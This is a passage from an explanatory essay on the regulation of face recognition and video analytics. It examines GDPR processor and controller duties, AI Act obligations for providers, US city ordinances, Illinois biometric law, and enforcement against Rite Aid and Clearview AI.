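If a future system recognised everyone correctly, the objection about unequal error rates would disappear, and so would arrests like those of Williams and Woodruff. Anyone who supports a ban only because of the figures from 2018 and 2019 should then stop supporting it, and should already be less confident in the case for banning live systems that run the best software at a strict threshold.

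The objection about unequal treatment also applies to how police use the technology. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that the choice of where to deploy live recognition can burden marginalised communities even if the technology has no bias. If police put cameras mainly in black neighbourhoods, even a system that makes no errors will find a larger share of the wanted people there than elsewhere. The National Physical Laboratory also calculated that the mix of people whose pictures police submit for searches can affect the fairness of the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

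Even if face recognition were perfectly accurate, people could still misinterpret a match. A match can prove that a man was in the shop, but not that he stole anything.

Greater accuracy also does not resolve fears about protest, since the Moscow police identified Nikolay Glukhin correctly. Nor does it stop an officer from looking up a former partner, or a later government from adding protesters to the watchlist. Someone can accept everything the industry says about NIST's tests and still support a ban for these reasons.

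### When regulation depends on obedience

The Met's arrests support the claim that face recognition finds people, whatever policy the force follows. The other assurances in the case for regulated use depend on how police behave. The software treats groups fairly only if police keep the match threshold high, and police chiefs in Britain lowered theirs again within a month. Human review protects suspects only if detectives look for independent evidence, and in Detroit it took a court-backed settlement to require that. A limit to serious crime protects protesters only if officers respect it when unsupervised, and some San Francisco officers ignored the city's ban by asking other agencies to run searches.

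Making face recognition safer also tends to make it less useful. The stricter setting for the national database cut possible matches by three quarters, and Detroit's stricter rules cut searches by nine tenths. Advocates of regulation therefore cannot claim both the leads that police got under loose rules and the fairness they would get under strict ones. The Met's live deployments are the best counterexample, since they combine hundreds of arrests with about ten false alerts a year. But they also require police to scan some 3,000 people for every arrest, and a lower error rate would not address a voter's objection to that.

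## What is required of companies that analyse footage for others

Police forces, councils and shops usually buy their video analysis software from a supplier, which may also store the recordings, run the searches and recommend a match threshold. Whether a customer keeps to its own rules therefore depends partly on which features the supplier has built and switched on.

In Europe, a supplier's duties depend on what it actually does with the footage. A supervisory authority can disregard a contract's description of the supplier as a processor.

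### Processor, controller or joint controller

A firm in Madrid that counts customers for a supermarket is a processor if it is separate from the supermarket and handles the footage only on the supermarket's behalf. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020), the client must decide the purpose and the "essential means", which are the kind of data, whose data they are, how long to keep them and who may see them. The processor may choose the software, the hardware and the detailed security measures. The firm can therefore pick the program that finds customers in the picture, but it can't decide to keep the footage for 30 days instead of three.

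A client can be a controller without seeing the personal data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company orders market research, specifies the questions and receives only statistics. The company is the controller and the research agency is its processor. By the same reasoning, a supermarket that sees only hourly totals is still responsible for the filming that produces them.

The match threshold of a face search is harder to classify because it affects how many innocent customers a guard will stop, even though it looks like a technical setting. A cautious supplier would explain this effect and have the client choose the threshold in writing.

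A company that sells software for the client's own computers and never handles the footage is not a processor, but a support contract can make it one. The EDPB treats a support company with regular access to systems full of personal data as a processor, but not a consultant who fixes one bug and might see some data by accident.

A supplier becomes a controller when it uses the data for its own purposes. The EDPB gives the example of an advertising company that uses a client's customer database to develop its own business. The company infringes the GDPR by exceeding the client's instructions, and it is responsible for the extra use as a controller. The Madrid firm would be in the same position if it copied one supermarket's matches into a product for other shops.

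Two or more parties are joint controllers if they decide the purposes and means together, or if their separate decisions complement each other so closely that the processing could not happen without all of them. In the *Fashion ID* case of 2019, an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The CJEU held the shop and Facebook jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

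A pooled watchlist would usually make the companies involved joint controllers. If three supermarkets add suspects to one list and the firm runs it as a service of its own, each shop's search depends on the others' entries. Under Article 26, the companies must agree who informs people and who answers requests, and make the essence of that agreement available to the people concerned. A person on the list can still exercise their rights against any of the companies. If the firm only stores three separate lists on one server, and no shop can search another's, each supermarket is the sole controller of its own list. Under either arrangement, the face search itself still needs an exception under Article 9.

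### Training on a client's footage

Suppliers want their clients' footage because software trained on it works better in real shops. If a supermarket asks its supplier to adjust the people-counting software to a dim entrance, the supplier is still following instructions. But if the supplier puts the improved model into the product it sells to everyone, it is pursuing its own purpose and needs its own legal basis.

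In January 2022, the French authority issued guidance on when processors may reuse clients' data for their own purposes. According to datenrecht.ch's *CNIL*, the guidance starts from the rule that processors may not use data on their own initiative. A client can permit a particular reuse in writing if it is compatible with the purpose for which the client collected the data, but a blanket permission in the supplier's standard terms is not enough. The people in the footage must also be told about the reuse. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thought the guidance would disappoint many suppliers, which had hoped to reuse data while remaining processors.

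A firm that analyses footage for others might justify training a people counter on footage with blurred faces, because the intrusion is small and the counter identifies nobody. Training a face search tool is much harder to justify, because shoppers do not expect a firm to use security footage of them to build a commercial product that can recognise people. If the firm computes templates of their faces to identify them, it needs an Article 9 exception as well as a legal ground.

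Under the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), suppliers may exceptionally use sensitive data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they apply the required safeguards. This exception could allow the firm to check whether its software makes more mistakes with black women, but it does not cover training to improve accuracy in general. The pending Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI, but they would still have to weigh that interest against the rights of the people filmed.

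A supplier that trains a model on unlawfully processed data risks a fine and may also have to erase the model. The EDPB said in December 2024 that authorities may order such erasure. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, had already made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models that the company had trained on its users' pictures.

### The contract, item by item

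Article 28(3) requires a binding written contract or an equivalent legal act, and both client and supplier are in breach if there is none. The contract must describe the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the work, the type of data, the groups of people affected, and the client's rights and duties. The EDPB wants enough detail for an outsider to understand the risks. It considers "personal data" too vague a description and gives the example of video of people entering and leaving a high-security facility, recorded to detect unlawful entry.

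The contract must then require the supplier to:

1. use the footage only on the client's documented instructions, unless EU or national law demands something else;
2. bind everyone who has access to confidentiality;
3. take the security measures that Article 32 requires;
4. hire subcontractors only under the conditions of Article 28;
5. help the client answer requests from people in the footage;
6. help the client with its own security, breach notices, impact assessments and consultations with the authority;
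7. delete or return the data at the end, as the client chooses;
8. give the client the information it needs to check all this, and allow audits and inspections.

Copying these requirements from the GDPR is not enough, because the contract has to explain how the supplier will meet them. The client can send instructions by e-mail, but an unrecorded telephone call is not enough. The supplier may suggest an auditor, but the client decides. The GDPR leaves open who pays for an audit, though the EDPB objects to fees so high that no client would ask for one.

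The supplier must also warn the client immediately if it believes an instruction breaks data-protection law. If the supermarket told the Madrid firm to search every customer's face for shoplifters, the firm would have to object. The EDPB suggests a clause that lets the supplier suspend the work until the client has answered. Complying under protest would be risky, because Article 82's limit on a processor's liability for damages does not apply if the supplier breaches its own duties or departs from the client's *lawful* instructions.

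Suppliers often write the contract and offer it without negotiation. The EDPB accepts this, but a small shop that signs unlawful terms remains responsible for them. The supplier must notify clients directly of any proposed change to the terms, not just post a new version on its website, and must get their approval.

Authorities do fine processors. In April 2022 the CNIL fined Dedalus Biologie, which sells software to medical laboratories, €1.5 million after data on almost 500,000 patients leaked. When two laboratories asked it to move data to another program, the company extracted more than they had requested. It had also secured the data badly and used contracts without the terms that Article 28(3) requires.

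### Subcontractors and transfers abroad

If the Madrid firm rents servers from one company and pays another to label video clips, it needs the supermarket's written authorisation for both. A specific authorisation covers a named subcontractor and task, and if the supermarket doesn't reply to a request in time, the firm must treat the request as refused. Under a general authorisation, the firm can use a new subcontractor unless the supermarket objects, but it must announce each one early enough for the supermarket to do so. Updating an online list without alerting clients is not enough.

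The firm must impose duties on its subcontractors that are in substance the same as its own, and it is fully liable to the supermarket for their failures. But the supermarket can't leave oversight of the subcontractors entirely to the firm. The EDPB (2024) said that controllers, here the supermarket, should have the identity of every processor and subcontractor in the chain readily available.

A firm that sends footage outside the European Economic Area needs the client's permission and a legal mechanism, such as a European Commission decision that the destination country protects data adequately or standard contract clauses approved by the Commission. Remote access can also be a transfer. If a separate company in India labels the clips on screen, the firm has transferred them, even if the files never leave Madrid. A contract that forbids transfers also stops the firm from giving the work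 to its own offices outside the EU.

Foreign police may also want the footage. If an American court subpoenas a Spanish shop's recordings from the firm, Article 48 makes the order enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. Any disclosure also needs a basis in EU law, so the subpoena alone does not entitle the firm to hand over the recordings.

### Security, deletion and access requests

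A supplier with hundreds of clients is an attractive target because one break-in can expose all of them. It should keep each client's data separate, encrypt the data and log which of its employees view footage. For biometric systems, the EDPB recommends storing templates and names in separate databases and making sure nobody can use a template from one system in another. If the supplier discovers a breach, it must tell the client without undue delay. The client then normally has 72 hours to notify the authority, so a contract might give the supplier at most 24 hours to report a breach to the client.

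When the contract ends, the video analytics company must delete or return every copy unless the law requires it to keep one, and should confirm the deletion. This covers backups, labels describing clothing, movement tracks and templates, as well as anything its subcontractors hold. If the company has mixed a client's clips into a training collection and can't find them again, it can't meet this obligation.

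The client decides whether a request for access is valid, but often only the supplier can find the person in the footage. Some suppliers need only forward requests, while others must extract the clip and blur everyone else. The client must meet the one-month deadline even if the supplier is slow. Software that searches footage by clothing makes these requests easier to answer. If someone remembers wearing a yellow coat on Tuesday afternoon, the software may find them within seconds. A shop that has bought such software would therefore find it hard to argue that its recordings can't be searched.

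### Keeping identification off by default

Article 25 requires the client to switch off unnecessary functions, but this duty does not directly bind a manufacturer that never handles the data. The EDPB therefore tells buyers to put such requirements in the purchase specification, so a supplier that ignores them should lose business.

Hiding the face search button does not prevent biometric processing, because some programs compute face templates in the background while importing a recording, to make later searches faster. In a safer design, the software computes no templates until an authorised person activates the function for a stated purpose, and it records who did so. An update should never turn the function on. A version of BriefCam without face recognition would have prevented the French police's unlawful use of that function.

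### The AI Act's duties for providers

Under the AI Act, a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name is a provider. The Act classes face search at a distance as high-risk, but not ordinary counting. A search for red jackets probably isn't high-risk either, because it neither identifies people by bodily traits nor infers protected characteristics from those traits. The European Commission's guidelines on this classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

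Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must:

- identify the risks to people's safety and rights, and reduce them;
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits;
- build in automatic logs, human oversight and protection against attacks;
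- run a quality management system;
- have the system assessed, declare that it conforms, attach the CE mark and register it.

The logs of a system that identifies people at a distance must show when someone used it, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. These records would help an auditor find unauthorised searches, which San Francisco's ordinance relies on officers to report themselves. For biometric systems, an outside body must carry out the assessment unless the provider has fully applied recognised European standards. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

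These duties begin on 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, they apply to a system already on the market or in service by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private shop could therefore keep using a system from before December 2027 indefinitely under the AI Act, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to sell early and to avoid redesigns, including some that would make the software fairer. The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards were late. That is a fair reason to postpone the duties, but it does not justify exempting old systems in private hands.

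### What the American ordinances mean for a bidder

San Francisco's ordinance binds city departments, so it affects suppliers through what those departments may buy. A department may buy a product with built-in face recognition only if no version without it is available, so suppliers have a commercial reason to offer a version that lacks it.

Bidders can also wait many months for a city to approve a camera policy. On 1 August 2025, San Francisco's Department of Public Works sent the city's technology committee a courtesy copy of its amended policy for cameras against illegal dumping. The Board of Supervisors passed the ordinance approving the policy on 9 June 2026, more than ten months later, and the ordinance took effect 31 days after enactment.

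San Francisco's code also requires approval for regular data-sharing, even when the agreement is only oral, so a supplier that runs cameras for shops can't offer the police a daily feed without approval.

The Somerville City Council's ordinance directly binds companies that work for the city. The sensible reading is that it restricts only what a company does for the city, since it applies to those "acting on behalf of" Somerville. Read literally, it would stop a company that sells face search anywhere from working for the city, because a vendor may not even retain such a system. Only the city is liable for damages, so its lawyers will probably ask the vendor to agree to reimburse it.

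### Illinois and its private lawsuits

Illinois regulates private companies directly. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of face geometry, fingerprints and a few other traits, but not photographs themselves. Before a company collects a face scan, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a deletion schedule and protect the data, and it may not sell them. A shop cannot realistically get a signature from everybody who walks in, so the law comes close to banning face recognition watchlists in shops.

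Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that plaintiffs need not show any further harm, and in 2023 that every scan counts as a separate violation. The legislature changed the second rule in August 2024, so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company using the same method. For a shop that negligently scans 3,000 customers ten times each, the change makes a large difference:

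Before: 3,000 × 10 × $1,000 = $30 million

After: 3,000 × $1,000 = $3 million

Both suppliers and their clients can be liable. Kronos sold employers time clocks that scanned workers' fingers, and workers sued it although it did not employ them. In 2020 a federal judge let the case proceed because the workers alleged that Kronos had itself obtained and stored their data. The company later settled for about $15.3 million. The law exempts contractors while they work for a state agency or local government, so a supplier to the Chicago police is much safer than one to a Chicago supermarket.

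### The order against Rite Aid

No US federal law deals specifically with face recognition in shops, but the FTC can act against unfair business practices. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition recklessly in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. Two suppliers had helped the company build a database of people it suspected of theft or other misconduct, often from blurred pictures. After false matches, staff followed customers, searched them or called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, the system matched one listed person more than 900 times in over 130 shops across the country, more than anyone could have visited in that time.

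The FTC said that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked false matches afterwards. One supplier had expressly declined in its contract to guarantee accuracy. Under the settlement, Rite Aid could not use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. A supplier could therefore have to delete a model it had developed from Rite Aid's pictures.

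The FTC's order against Rite Aid took effect in 2024, and the ban was to run until 2029. The order now has little practical effect on the company, which went bankrupt a second time and closed its last shops in October 2025. The order does not bind other retailers, but it shows what the FTC considered unfair at the time. The FTC also accused a supplier, IntelliVision, of claiming without adequate evidence that its face recognition software was free of racial and gender bias, and finalised an order against such claims in January 2025.

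### Clearview AI

All these rules can be enforced only if an authority can reach the supplier. Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied photographs of faces from websites and social media since 2017. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority put the collection at more than 30 billion pictures. Clearview computes a template of each face. A police officer who uploads a picture of an unknown person gets similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview is a controller because it decided on its own to collect the pictures, before any client asked for a search.

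European authorities found that Clearview had no legal ground for this. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with its order. The Netherlands followed with €30.5 million in 2024:

20 + 20 + 20 + 5.2 + 30.5 = €95.7 million

Britain's ICO had imposed a further £7.5 million in May 2022.

Clearview denies that these authorities have jurisdiction. It has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there. But Article 3(2)(b) of the GDPR also covers companies outside the EU if their processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside it. The two sides dispute whether Clearview itself monitors people or only supplies a search tool to police forces that do.

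In October 2023, a British tribunal found that Clearview's processing was related to its clients' monitoring, but cancelled the ICO's fine because those clients were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope. The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025. It held that the exclusion for foreign states does not protect a private company that sells them a service, and that collecting and sorting data automatically for possible later use can itself amount to monitoring. The ruling established the ICO's jurisdiction but did not make the fine final, because the case went back to the lower tribunal to decide Clearview's appeal on its merits.

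The Upper Tribunal has the better argument, because if a company could escape the GDPR by leaving the last step to a foreign client, anyone could build a database of European faces abroad and sell access to it. But no European authority had reported collecting any of the fines against Clearview by October 2025, when noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria. The Dutch authority had said it was looking into whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

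Authorities can reach Clearview's clients more easily than the company itself. Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 after officers had used the service without authorisation. American plaintiffs have also achieved more against Clearview than European regulators have. In 2022 the company settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gives the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. They will be paid only if the stake or an alternative share of revenue produces cash.

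### One supplier, four clients

Suppose the Madrid firm now sells three functions: counting people, searching recordings by clothing, and searching by face. Its clients are a Spanish supermarket, a French town, and one city department each in Somerville and San Francisco. It runs the software on its own servers and follows each client's instructions.

| Client | People counting | Clothing search | Face search |
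|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish supermarket | On, if it keeps only totals and tells customers about the analysis | On for specific incidents, within a short storage period and with logged access | Off, because no Article 9 exception covers all customers |
| French town | On for anonymous statistics that trigger no immediate action | Off for the town's own searches | Off |
| Somerville department | On, if the software takes no information from faces and the city gives any other approval it needs | On, if the software ignores faces and the city approves it | Not installed |
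| San Francisco department | On, after the supervisors approve a policy | On, after the supervisors approve a policy; the police may start up to a year before submitting one | Not installed, because a version without it exists |

Legitimate interest can justify the supermarket's customer counter if the firm discards the pictures quickly and does not recognise returning customers. It can also justify searching footage by clothing after a theft, since this spares a guard from watching hours of uninvolved shoppers. Using the search to follow customers from shelf to shelf for marketing would be a different purpose and need its own justification.

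Whether the French town must let people object to being counted depends on the purpose of the count. The CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024) allows software to produce anonymous totals without a right to object, on certain conditions, as when a metro operator shows passengers which carriages are emptiest. The town could rely on this exemption for statistics if it used a year of totals to redesign a square. The exemption would not apply if an alert sent officers to the square as soon as the count passed 500, because the purpose would then be operational. A French local authority can now set aside the right to object by its own decision in areas where the law gives it powers, but not for policing.

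The town's street cameras also need the prefect's permission, which lasts five years. In its guide for local authorities, the CNIL (2024) says only people this permission authorises may view the recordings. The firm's engineers therefore can't open a clip to investigate a fault just because they have the password.

The legality of clothing search is disputed. The CNIL (2024) accepts software that analyses recordings for judicial investigations, under conditions in the code of criminal procedure, and Biometric Update reports that these include a magistrate's authorisation. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) argued that Moirans, a town near Grenoble that used BriefCam, is not a criminal investigator, and disputed the CNIL's view that the use could be lawful under certain conditions. The group asked the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble to stop the town, with a penalty of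 €1,024 for each day of delay, and in January 2025 the court found the town's use unlawful. The Madrid firm should leave clothing search off unless a clear legal basis covers the particular use.

In Somerville the firm needs a separate version of its software without face search, because the department would breach the ban even if the feature were locked behind a disabled licence key. The counter has to work from body outlines, not faces. The face ban doesn't cover clothing search, but a separate Somerville ordinance on surveillance technology can require the council's approval.

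The version without face search that the firm builds for Somerville also suits San Francisco. Once that version exists, no San Francisco department can truthfully state that the product is available only with face search.

Because the firm is established in Spain, the GDPR's rules for processors apply to its work for San Francisco and Somerville, even though the cities' departments are outside the GDPR. It must secure footage from San Francisco and keep records of its processing, as it would for footage from Madrid. If it trained its face search on Somerville's recordings, it would break that city's ban as a vendor. It would also be a controller under the GDPR and need a legal ground for the training.
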